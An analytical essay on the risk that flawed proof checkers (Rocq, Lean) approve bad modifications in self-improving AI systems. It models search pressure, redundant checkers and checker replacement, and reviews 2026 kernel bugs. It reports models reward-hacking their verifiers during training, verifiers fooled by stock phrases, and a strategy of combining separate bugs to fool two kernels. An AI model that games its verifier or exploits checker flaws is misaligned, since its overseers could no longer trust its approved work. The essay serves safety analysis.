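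The evidence on ordinary formulas is encouraging but limited. The OpFuzz researchers regularly ran both solvers on their unaltered starting formulas and very rarely saw a bug. But most of those formulas came from a public collection used in an annual competition, so the solvers' developers had already had many chances to fix the bugs they exposed. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) found the same contrast between original and altered formulas using STORM, which builds new formulas from pieces of old ones. STORM exposed 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers, none of which the original formulas had triggered.

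## How does search for acceptable modifications find a checker's flaws?

A checker also determines which proposals enter the chain. If real improvements are rare, most of the proposals a flawed checker approves may be bad, even if it approves only a small fraction of the bad ones it checks.

Suppose that a checker has a flaw. Let g be the share of all proposals that are good and pass, and b the share that are bad but slip through. The chance that an accepted proposal is bad is then

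b / (b + g).

This is the trigger rate r, because r is the chance that one approval sets off the flaw. In the table below, g falls while b stays at 10^-6, so the checker and its flaw never change. The last column assumes a 10% prior chance that the checker has the flaw.

| Good proposals that pass (g) | Proposals per approval | Chance that an approval is false (r) | Risk over 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
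| 10^-2 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.95% |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 10^-4 | 9,900 | 1% | 10% |
| 10^-6 | 500,000 | 50% | 10% |

A self-improving system will probably make the easy improvements first and so move down this table over time. If a chain with a flawed checker makes 1,000 approvals at each of the first three levels, the chance of at least one false approval is 9.5% after the first 1,000, 67% after 2,000 and almost 100% after 3,000.

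The expected number of false approvals is b times the number of proposals, whatever g is. With b = 10^-6, a flawed checker has an even chance of making a false approval within about 690,000 proposals. That many proposals yield about 6,900 approvals when improvements are common, but only one or two when g has fallen to 10^-6.

Stopping the search while improvements still exist may therefore be sensible. If a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a good modification does good, trying another proposal is worthwhile only if g is more than 1,000 times b. In this example, the system should stop once g falls below 10^-3. However, b is hard to measure because false approvals look like correct ones.

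### What search cannot change

As g approaches zero, r approaches 1, but the risk can't exceed q because search can't create a flaw in a checker that has none.

This ceiling applies to a forecast made before the search. Once the checker has approved something, the approval can be much more likely to be false than q suggests. Suppose q is 10%, b is 10^-6, g is 10^-8, and the system can try up to a million proposals. Before the search, the chance of a false approval is 6.3%. But a sound checker would approve something in only about 1% of such searches, compared with 64% for a flawed checker. If the search does produce an approval, the first one has an 87% chance of being false.

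The ceiling is also useful only if q is low, and the bug record for Rocq suggests that q was close to 1 for most of Rocq's releases. With such a checker, the chain's safety depends mainly on keeping r small.

Even random proposals would produce the selection described so far, so it requires no learning or intent. Training a system to get proposals accepted, or deliberately searching for bugs, can raise r much faster.

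### Training that rewards approval

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train language models. The model attempts many tasks, a verifier checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that passed.

If training made every accepted attempt more likely by the same factor, b and g would grow in proportion and r would stay the same. But a trick that fools the verifier on many tasks earns a reward on each of them, while honest work earns one only when it succeeds.

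Suppose that one attempt in a million uses a trick that always passes the checker, and that honest attempts pass half the time. If training makes each approach as common in the next round as it was among the accepted attempts, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts doubles every round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
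| 15 | 3% | 52% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 25 | 97% | 99% |

For most of this period, the pass rate gives almost no warning. The trick also spreads faster when honest attempts rarely pass. It makes up half of all attempts after six rounds if honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, but after about 131 rounds if they pass 90% of the time.

Something like this happened during the training of a model that writes Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes an "explosive surge" in the pass rate around the 80th training step. The reward depended on whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem still had its original definition, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The researchers added a program that inspects the structure of each proof for signs of cheating, then resumed training from step 80. On 1,024 training problems, Lean's basic check accepted 97.9%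 of the proofs from the model that had learned to cheat and 69.8% of those from the model trained with the repaired reward.

That flaw was in the code around the kernel, as was one described in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which found at least three invalid proofs among those claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that suggests proof steps could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the same model when arguing that researchers should audit machine-made proofs at the kernel level. A sound kernel gives little protection if the system's reward or adoption rule relies on a message from another part of the program.

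Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a trick that the model has already tried, and a trick with a probability of 10^-12 per attempt may never appear. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore goes too far in concluding that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". But the cases do show that a model can find a loophole without anyone asking it to look for one.

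*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple task to separate learning to pass from learning to be correct. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a given rule. A correct answer needs all six pairs, but the verifier checks only the last. Each digit is a 1 or a 2, so a random answer has a one-in-four chance of passing and a one-in-4,096 chance of being correct. Training can't correct this by itself because it compares rewards within a group of attempts. Once every attempt in a group passes, their rewards are equal, so training no longer favors the correct ones.

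### Why the average error rate can mislead

Language models used as verifiers are much easier to fool than a proof kernel, but they show clearly how r depends on the proposals. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could often get a wrong answer accepted. With such tricks, the average rate of false approvals was 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 14.6% for GPT-4o, but 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. The review also describes a model trained against a verifier that scores each step of its reasoning. Rephrasing the model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, so much of the gain had come from wording.

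A verifier can do well on a fixed test and then fail during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with several verifiers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded the answers to 1,000 sampled problems for comparison. One verifier, a small language model with strong test results, gave rewards that matched GPT-4o's grades well for about 450 training iterations. Its rewards then diverged sharply from those grades, which fell steeply towards the end, and the training eventually collapsed. The other verifiers' rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout.

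Some researchers are less worried about verifier errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes this view and cites earlier work in which Qwen models learned from incorrect rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats the verifier as a channel that randomly corrupts the true reward, and proposes corrections.

Whether training with an imperfect verifier favors good answers depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed. If it accepts good answers 80% of the time and every bad answer has the same 10% chance of passing, good answers receive eight times as much reward on average, and training favors them. If the verifier instead always accepts one recognizable tenth of the bad answers and always rejects the rest, its average rate of false approvals is still 10%, but answers in that tenth receive more reward on average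 than good ones, so training favors those bad answers.

Independent errors therefore do less damage here than a shared flaw with the same average error rate, because they give the model no pattern to learn. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges that the errors of language-model verifiers are neither uniform nor independent. It also uses a lower standard of success than a self-modifying system may need, since a trained model can be useful despite many wrongly rewarded answers, while a single false approval in a chain might corrupt the checker.

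### Seven proofs of False in 72 hours

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in Rocq and in three Lean proof checkers (the official kernel and two alternatives, nanoda and lean4lean). In about 72 hours, with tips from experts, it found seven in Rocq. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in the official kernel.

The model found seven soundness bugs in Rocq in 72 hours. People had previously found roughly one a year, so the model's rate was about 850 times as high.

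That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Rocq's bug list averages nearly three entries a year, which would reduce the ratio to about 310, and version 9.1 alone fixed five inconsistencies in 2025. The developers who found the earlier bugs were also doing other work, while the model did nothing but search for three days. The seven proofs of False may also have come from fewer than seven distinct bugs. The release notes for version 9.2.0 list one repair to the termination check that closed three reports. The search would still be remarkable if it had found only two or three distinct bugs.

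Public vulnerability records help to date some of these bugs. VulnCheck credits Stérin with finding two bugs in Rocq's termination check, including the one present since version 8.20. The other, described in *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, caused the check to miss some indirect recursive calls. VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected, so this second bug may be much older.

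Rocq's developers repaired both bugs in version 9.2.0, at the end of March. But NVD's *CVE-2026-72703*, the US government's entry for the bug from version 8.20, dates from 24 August, and Red Hat (2026) opened its report on the other bug the same day. Anyone who counted bugs by these dates would see a burst of new flaws in August, five months after the repairs.

VulnCheck credits Yann Leray, rather than Stérin, with finding one of the bugs recorded that day, the flaw in the termination check that was still present in 9.2.0. Leray also wrote the March repair. According to OSV, the demonstration of the flaw uses two additional axioms. These are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the fault lies in the check.

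VulnCheck's *Universe checking state desynchronised after module close* credits Gaëtan Gilbert with a bug that could leave Rocq reporting universe checking as on when the kernel was no longer enforcing it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, neither Rocq's status report nor its list of a proof's assumptions would reveal the problem. A self-modifying system that used those two tools to audit its own approvals would have missed the bug.

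### Eight repairs to Lean in a month

Lean's official kernel had survived Stérin's search, but between 22 July and 21 August 2026 its developers released repairs for eight soundness bugs.

| Version | Date | Soundness bugs newly repaired | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | 1 | Definitions whose contents Lean keeps hidden |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | 1 | Nested data types |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | 3 | Module system, universe levels, internal names |
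| 4.33.1 | 21 August | 3 | Comparison of expressions, recognition of propositions, memory management |

Patrick Hulin discovered the bug fixed in 4.32.1 with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker would need to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel to exploit it. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little danger in practice. It did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Comparator keeps untrusted code away from the final check.

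The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, fixed in version 4.32.2, could get past Comparator. Lean (2026) lists three new bug fixes in version 4.33.0, and one of those bugs could get past Comparator too, unless the user also ran another checker such as nanoda. The same release fixed one further problem that might have affected soundness and made several precautionary changes.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported the three bugs repaired in 4.33.1. With one of them, the kernel's verdict on whether two expressions were equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier (Lean, 2026), which is unusual for a proof checker. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two different proofs of False. Another bug could take effect only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

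The release also replaced an outdated arithmetic library in the official Linux version, because bugs in the library could produce wrong results in rare cases. A shared flaw in a checker can therefore come from code that its developers did not write.

The September release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) highlight the same three bugs from Selsam, so they should not be counted again. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* attributes the discoveries to "AI adversarial testing", in which a model tries to break a program.

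Such testing also finds faults outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found in a basic function for cutting up text while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault let Lean 4.33.1 display its usual blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, so a system that relied only on the check marks would have accepted it.

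Stérin's search missed at least one of the eight soundness bugs in Lean, unless all eight entered the code after March. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding a proof of False when the checker has a flaw. If the probability of a flaw was 90% before the search, finding nothing lowers it only to 82%.

### A discovery rate is not a trigger rate

A high discovery rate doesn't imply a high trigger rate, because someone looking for a bug tries inputs that ordinary users would almost never write.

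For example, if Stérin's model had tested one candidate proof a minute, it would have made 4,320 attempts, and about one in 600 would have succeeded. We could infer almost nothing from that rate about the chance that an ordinary mathematician's next proof is invalid. Similarly, according to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who check only their own work.

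Evidence from less hostile use is more reassuring. In December 2025 Rute wrote that cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable had been "rare so far", although he expected there could be more. He wrote this before the discoveries of 2026, when many of the models in use were much weaker.

A self-modifying system falls between an ordinary user and an attacker. If it writes each proposal to make a real improvement and submits it only once, its r may be close to the rate in ordinary use. If it generates millions of proposals and learns from whatever passes, r could move towards the rate a deliberate search achieves. Its designers can't tell from the checker alone which rate applies.

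It can also be unclear whether a flaw was found through training or deliberate search. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, points out that OpenAI's models may have found some of the Lean bugs during training, while looking for an easier way to earn rewards. If so, those discoveries would be direct evidence that training can raise r for a proof kernel as well as for weaker verifiers.

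### Is the stock of bugs running out?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes the optimistic view that the number of bugs is finite and AI search will find them all. On this view, the burst of discoveries in 2026 is good news, because each repaired bug leaves one fewer for a future system to exploit. The more worrying reading is that many bugs had gone unnoticed in programs that experts trusted.

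AI search can cause a burst of bug discoveries and still leave a checker with fewer hidden bugs. In a steady state, the average number of hidden bugs equals the number introduced per year multiplied by the average number of years they stay hidden. If three bugs are introduced each year and each stays hidden for five years, a checker has 15 hidden bugs on average. If AI search reduces the average time hidden to one month, the number falls to 0.25. If bugs also arrive at random, the chance that the checker has none at a given moment rises from almost zero to 78%. During the transition, the search would find most of the existing bugs in a short time, which would produce the burst.

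Some of the repairs may also remove several bugs at once. Since August, Lean's kernel has checked certain rules it generates for data types, which it previously added without checking. This could block flaws that nobody has found yet.

However, new bugs keep appearing. The termination-check bug from Rocq 8.20 was fairly recent, and developers continue to add features. Repairs can also be incomplete. Lean's developers needed a second change to correct the kernel's test for whether something is a proposition, because another file contained a copy of the old code.

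Comparing independent searches gives an estimate of how many bugs remain. If two searches find 10 bugs each and five are the same, each search has found half of the other's bugs, which suggests a total of about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. This method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

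The public record is not detailed enough to properly estimate how many such bugs there are. Release notes usually name only the first person to report a bug, so they would leave out most repeated discoveries. The Lean release notes credit Hulin, Kumar and Selsam with five different bugs and mention no overlap, which would suggest a large number of bugs if the record were complete. The timing of discoveries gives some indirect evidence of overlap. skybrian quotes de Moura as saying that a bug in nanoda and the bug behind the false Collatz disproof came to light within about a week of each other. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that this happened because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. If he is right, the next generation of models may find bugs that the current ones can't.

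Even a long period without discoveries wouldn't prove that no flaws remain. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* classifies a kernel's soundness as a Π1 statement, a claim that a checkable property holds in each of infinitely many cases. A single proof of False would refute soundness, but no number of failed searches can establish it. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post on the Collatz episode, acknowledges the possibility that "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

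*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by Max and Thomas, describes a $256 bet between them. Both expect more bugs, but they disagree about whether one will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers then take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof caused an error as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary source code.

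Thomas's argument depends on people having a reason to look, as they do when someone disproves a famous conjecture. The 40,000th small improvement to a self-modifying system probably won't give them one.

Stronger models help outside engineers find flaws and also help the system trigger them, and these effects can cancel out. If q is 10%, and engineers are as likely to repair the flaw after each approval as the system is to trigger it, the lifetime risk is about 5%, whether both rates are one in a million or one in 1,000. The risk falls to 0.9% if the engineers' rate becomes ten times the system's, and rises to 9.1% if the system's rate becomes ten times the engineers'. Searching the checker thoroughly before the chain begins lets engineers repair the flaws they find before the system can trigger them.

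## Does a second checker help when the first is flawed?

A system can also require two checkers to approve each modification, so that a bad one gets through only if both are wrong about it. The second checker helps less the more often the two are wrong about the same modifications. Correlated errors are therefore harmful here, although along a chain they raise the chance, for a given error rate, that no bad modification gets through.

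Suppose two errors each have probability p. The probability that both happen is p² + C, where C, their covariance, is zero if the errors are independent and positive if each makes the other more likely.

If the errors are false approvals at two steps of a chain, the chain survives only if neither happens. The probability of that is

1 − 2p + (p² + C) = (1 − p)² + C,

so a positive C helps. If they are the errors of two checkers judging the same bad modification, the protection fails with probability p² + C, so a positive C hurts. With p = 0.1, going from independence to perfect correlation raises the two-step chain's chance of survival from 81% to 90%. It also raises the chance that both checkers are wrong from 1% to 10%, at which point the second checker adds nothing.

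### Why separately written checkers fail together

Two teams working separately can still make the same mistake, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this idea as a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Imagine everyone who might write a checker for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of their checkers that would fail on input x. (Here, failing means approving a bad proposal.) If we draw two of these checkers at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the draws are separate. Averaging over the inputs that come up in use gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

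P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both checkers would fail if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can come up. So separately written checkers fail independently only if every proposal is equally likely to fool them. Otherwise, as in the bent coin example, with the input in place of the coin, the two failures are independent only to someone who knows the input.

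Suppose each checker's failure probability θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. One checker then fails with probability 0.001, so two would fail together with probability 10^-6 if their failures were independent. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10^-4, a hundred times as high. Once the first checker has failed, we know the input is hard, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

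A third checker lowers the risk to 10^-5, and each further one divides it by ten, rather than by the 1,000 expected if checkers failed independently. If some inputs would fool every checker that anyone might write, the risk can never fall below those inputs' share of the total.

Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in majority votes, which suit a system that must always produce an answer. On an input that more than half of the possible checkers get wrong, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Requiring all the checkers to approve avoids this problem but causes more false rejections.

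Hardware has the same weakness. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that redundant components fail together more often than independence predicts whenever their failure probability varies with operating conditions. Running every check twice to catch errors caused by stray particles therefore helps less if particles are much more common at some times than at others.

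The 10^-4 in the example is an average over all possible pairs of checkers, but a system would use the same pair for its whole chain. The risk over the chain therefore depends on how joint failures are spread among the pairs. The table gives this risk for 10,000 proposals in two cases, both with an average of 10^-4.

| How checkers fail on the hard inputs | Risk with one checker | Risk with two |
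|---|---|---|
| All hard inputs use one trick, which always fools one checker in ten | 10% | 1% |
| Each checker fails on its own random tenth of them | 99.995% | 63% |

If a checker's errors come from a single shared flaw, most pairs include at least one checker without it. But if almost every pair has some inputs on which both checkers fail, a long chain will probably reach such an input.

### Making the checkers different on purpose

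If the two checkers come from different design methods, each method has its own θ, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If θ_A is 0.1 on one set of inputs, θ_B is 0.1 on a different set, and both are 0 elsewhere, the checkers never fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989) concluded in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that deliberately different versions could in theory do better than independent ones.

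*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models that write, defend and test software, proposes using a set of known flaws to measure whether two checkers fail independently. Its ratio is 1 if the failures are independent, higher if the checkers tend to miss the same flaws, and lower if they tend to miss different ones. The paper warns that a builder and a verifier based on the same model share the prior that determines what they find difficult. A self-modifying system that wrote its own second checker would have this problem.

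Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether forced diversity is worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used it on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing rejected it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defense against errors in the requirements. Two checkers that correctly enforce the same wrong requirement will approve the same bad modifications.

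It takes less work to run the same program again on a slightly different version of the input. In an experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, programs that had failed on an input ran again on a slightly changed version. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. This approach might work against some checker bugs, such as the one in Lean that made a verdict depend on earlier comparisons, but a missing check would usually still be missing on the second run.

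### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The formulas don't show how strongly the failures of real programs are correlated. By the 1980s, engineers were relying on N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and compares their results. For example, two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The usual reliability calculations assumed that such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

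Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not filter out the same errors from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

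Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

How much a second program helped depended heavily on which one it was. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs, so it would have caught none of version 8's errors. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average. Version 21, also from Irvine, failed 92 times but never on the same input as any of the Virginia programs, so it would have caught all of version 8's errors.

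Four of Knight and Leveson's programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these shared errors.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. They argued that the programming task was small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

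*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the number of identical faults was the wrong thing to count. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, faults that looked unrelated had often caused failures on the same input, and the six-program study had not tested for independence. A NASA team led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

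Another objection was that a vote goes wrong only if the failing programs produce similar errors. This has some force for programs that each produce 241 results, because two of them can fail in different ways, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. It doesn't apply to checkers, which only accept or reject, because two checkers that are both wrong about a bad proposal will both accept it.

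Redundancy helped a great deal despite the correlation. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%, a rate about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures only from 387 to 131, but 68% of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification,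 which was the same one the students had used.

Experiments like these are possible only because the programs fail fairly often. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If two checkers failed together once in 10^12 proposals, a billion tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a joint failure.

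### How many bugs do Rocq's two checkers share?

Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rechecks compiled proof files but shares code with the main checker. The Coq bug list has a field for the coqchk versions each bug affects, which allows a rough count of shared flaws.

| Effect of the bug | Entries |
|---|---|
| Main checker only | 27 |
| Both checkers | 9 |
| Main checker, with the effect on coqchk unknown, uncertain or blank | 17 |
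| coqchk only | 2 |

The checker coqchk shared between 17% and 49% of the 53 bugs outside coqchk itself, depending on how many of the 17 unknown entries it shared. Leaving out the unknown entries would give 25%, but that is probably too low because ten of them concern basic typing rules or axioms in the standard library. Any checker that accepts a false library axiom will also accept what follows from it.

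The 27 bugs that coqchk avoided also make it look more independent than it is. It avoided 19 of them because they involve Rocq's two fast evaluators, which coqchk doesn't have. Its record on the remaining 34 bugs is much weaker, with eight avoided, nine shared and 17 unknown.

Repairs can also reach one checker later than the other. One bug in universe polymorphism affected the main checker up to version 8.8 but coqchk up to 8.9.

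A second checker that can only veto a modification should never cause a false approval. However, one of the two bugs that affected only coqchk could let a crafted file run arbitrary code. If coqchk had enough access to the rest of the system, such a file might change the verdict or interfere with the main checker.

Even a small shared component can keep a second check from catching errors the first one misses. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same set of constants. No input could have made them disagree about a status code, so their agreement was no evidence that the code was right. Someone found the errors only by going back to the catalogue's documentation.

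### The case for several Lean kernels

De Moura has argued for checking Lean proofs with several independent kernels. His example is an arithmetic bug from 2022 that affected the official kernel but not nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. De Moura claimed that an attacker would have to exploit the same bug in all the kernels.

Some of the bugs that OpenAI's models found in August 2026 support him. According to the Lean release notes for version 4.33.1, nanoda rejected both proofs of False that exploited the order of earlier comparisons. The memory bug didn't affect nanoda either, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Kernels that don't depend on the outdated arithmetic library would catch the errors that library caused.

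The third of those bugs, in how the kernel recognizes propositions, shows that separately written checkers can fail together. Nanoda accepted the same invalid proof as the official kernel, even though a different person wrote Nanoda in a different language. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of coincidence. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

But lean4lean shared the official kernel's flaw that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, because that part of its code was a port of the official code. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Each alternative kernel seems to catch a proof that the other would have missed, which is a good reason to run both. However, Stérin's search found bugs in both, so even adding a third kernel doesn't guarantee that every false proof will be caught.

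### Two different bugs in one proof

The Collatz case also showed that an attacker does not need the same bug in every kernel. When Kumar published the false disproof on 25 July 2026, it passed both the official kernel and a version of nanoda that was about a week old. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes, it exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel never inspected one part of the proof. The old nanoda did inspect that part, but it lacked a different check and wrongly accepted what was there.

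An attacker who put two errors side by side, one for each checker, would usually fail, because each checker would reject the error meant for the other. But if one checker has a blind spot where it accepts anything, the attacker can fill it with whatever fools the other. The Lean Language Reference confirms that the nature of this bug allowed it to be combined with unrelated bugs in another checker.

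A proposal that fools both checkers is much easier to find by search than by chance. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 sets off the flaw in the first checker, one in 1,000 sets off the flaw in the second, and the two are independent. Then only one random proposal in a million fools both. But if a proposer can try each checker separately, the attempts add instead of multiplying, so it needs only about 1,000 to find each flaw, or 2,000 in total, plus the work of combining the two flaws in one proposal.

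The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller give average failure rates over the inputs that come up in use. Two checkers can rarely fail together on average and still share an input that fools both, and a proposer that searches for such inputs needs to find only one. Designers could hide which checker rejected a proposal, but that helps little if the system can run its own copies of both.

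Lean's developers were more optimistic, concluding that checking with an independent kernel still works because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. They said users must keep both kernels up to date, but this advice is less useful to a self-modifying system, which may adopt a bad change before a fix exists.

Kumar believes the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. If it had, that public report about one checker gave the model half of what it needed to get the proof past anyone who had not yet updated.

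### A second checker that may have no flaw

No amount of search can get a bad modification past a checker that has no flaw. If two checkers have flaws independently, with probabilities q_A and q_B, the risk that a bad modification passes both is therefore at most q_A × q_B, however long the chain is. That limit is 1% if each checker has a 10% chance of a flaw, and 81% if each has a 90% chance, which may be closer to the truth for large proof checkers.

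The two checkers' flaws may be correlated, because the same features are hard for everyone to implement. But the probability that both checkers are flawed cannot exceed the smaller of their individual flaw probabilities, q_A and q_B. Adding a checker with a 1% chance of a flaw therefore limits the risk that both are flawed to 1%, however bad the first checker is and however correlated their flaws are. The 1% has to include the chance that the axioms are false or that a hostile proposal can interfere with the second checker.

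It may therefore be better to pair a complicated checker with a very simple one, as Sizewell B did with its protection systems, than with another of similar size. A simple proof checker would have to omit features such as fast evaluators, so it would be slower and might be unable to check some valid proofs.

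## What happens when the system also changes its checker?

A self-modifying system may have good reasons to replace its checker, such as gaining speed or accepting new kinds of proof. The Gödel machine allows this, since an approved candidate may overwrite almost everything. But the ceiling q applies to only one version of a checker, so each replacement can add risk.

Suppose that the system installs a new checker after every m modifications. Each version has a new flaw with probability q, independently of the others, and any flaw causes a false approval before the system replaces that version. A chain of n modifications uses n/m versions, so

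P(at least one false approval) ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^(n/m).

With a million modifications, a new checker every 10,000 and q = 1%, the chain uses 100 checker versions and has a 63% risk. If the system had kept its first checker throughout, the risk would have been at most 1%. The 63% comes from the formula for independent trials, with checker versions in place of approvals. Risk again grows with the length of the chain, and it passes 50% after about 69 versions.

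The system may also replace a flawed version before the flaw takes effect. If the trigger rate is r, each version contributes q[1 − (1 − r)^m] instead of q. The table uses r = 10^-3 and q = 1% for a chain of a million modifications.

| Modifications per version (m) | Versions | Risk over the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9.6% |
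| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% |

The first row is the independent-trial model with p = qr, and the last is the shared-flaw model, so those two models are the extremes of this one. The rows differ less if flaws are hard to trigger. With r = 10^-6, the risk is 0.99% with a new checker every 10,000 modifications and 0.63% with a fixed checker.

The total risk can also stay bounded if the checkers improve quickly enough. If the first version has a 1% chance of a flaw and each later version has half the chance of the one before, then by the union bound the chance that any version has a flaw is at most 2%, however many versions follow. Wu and colleagues avoid the question by keeping their test in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite.

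### When does a new version lower the risk?

The version model treats every new checker as if it were written from scratch. But most updates keep nearly all of the old code, and the Rocq record suggests that many new bugs come with new features. If the chance of a new flaw is proportional to the amount of new code, and each of the 99 replacements rewrites a tenth of the checker, the risk falls from 63% to about 10%.

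A new version of a checker that reuses old code also keeps that code's flaws. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as affected by the kernel flaw behind the false Collatz disproof. If that range is right, a system that upgraded through all those versions would have had the same flaw the whole time.

An update can therefore remove a flaw, keep it or add another. Let h be the chance that an existing flaw survives the update, and a the chance that the update adds a new one. If the old checker had a flaw with probability q, the new one has a flaw with probability

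1 − (1 − hq)(1 − a).

For small probabilities, this is lower than q if a is less than (1 − h)q, meaning that the update is more likely to remove a flaw than to add one. For example, an update that removes an existing flaw half the time and adds a new one 10% of the time reduces a bad checker's flaw probability from 90% to about 50%, but raises a good checker's from 1% to about 10%.

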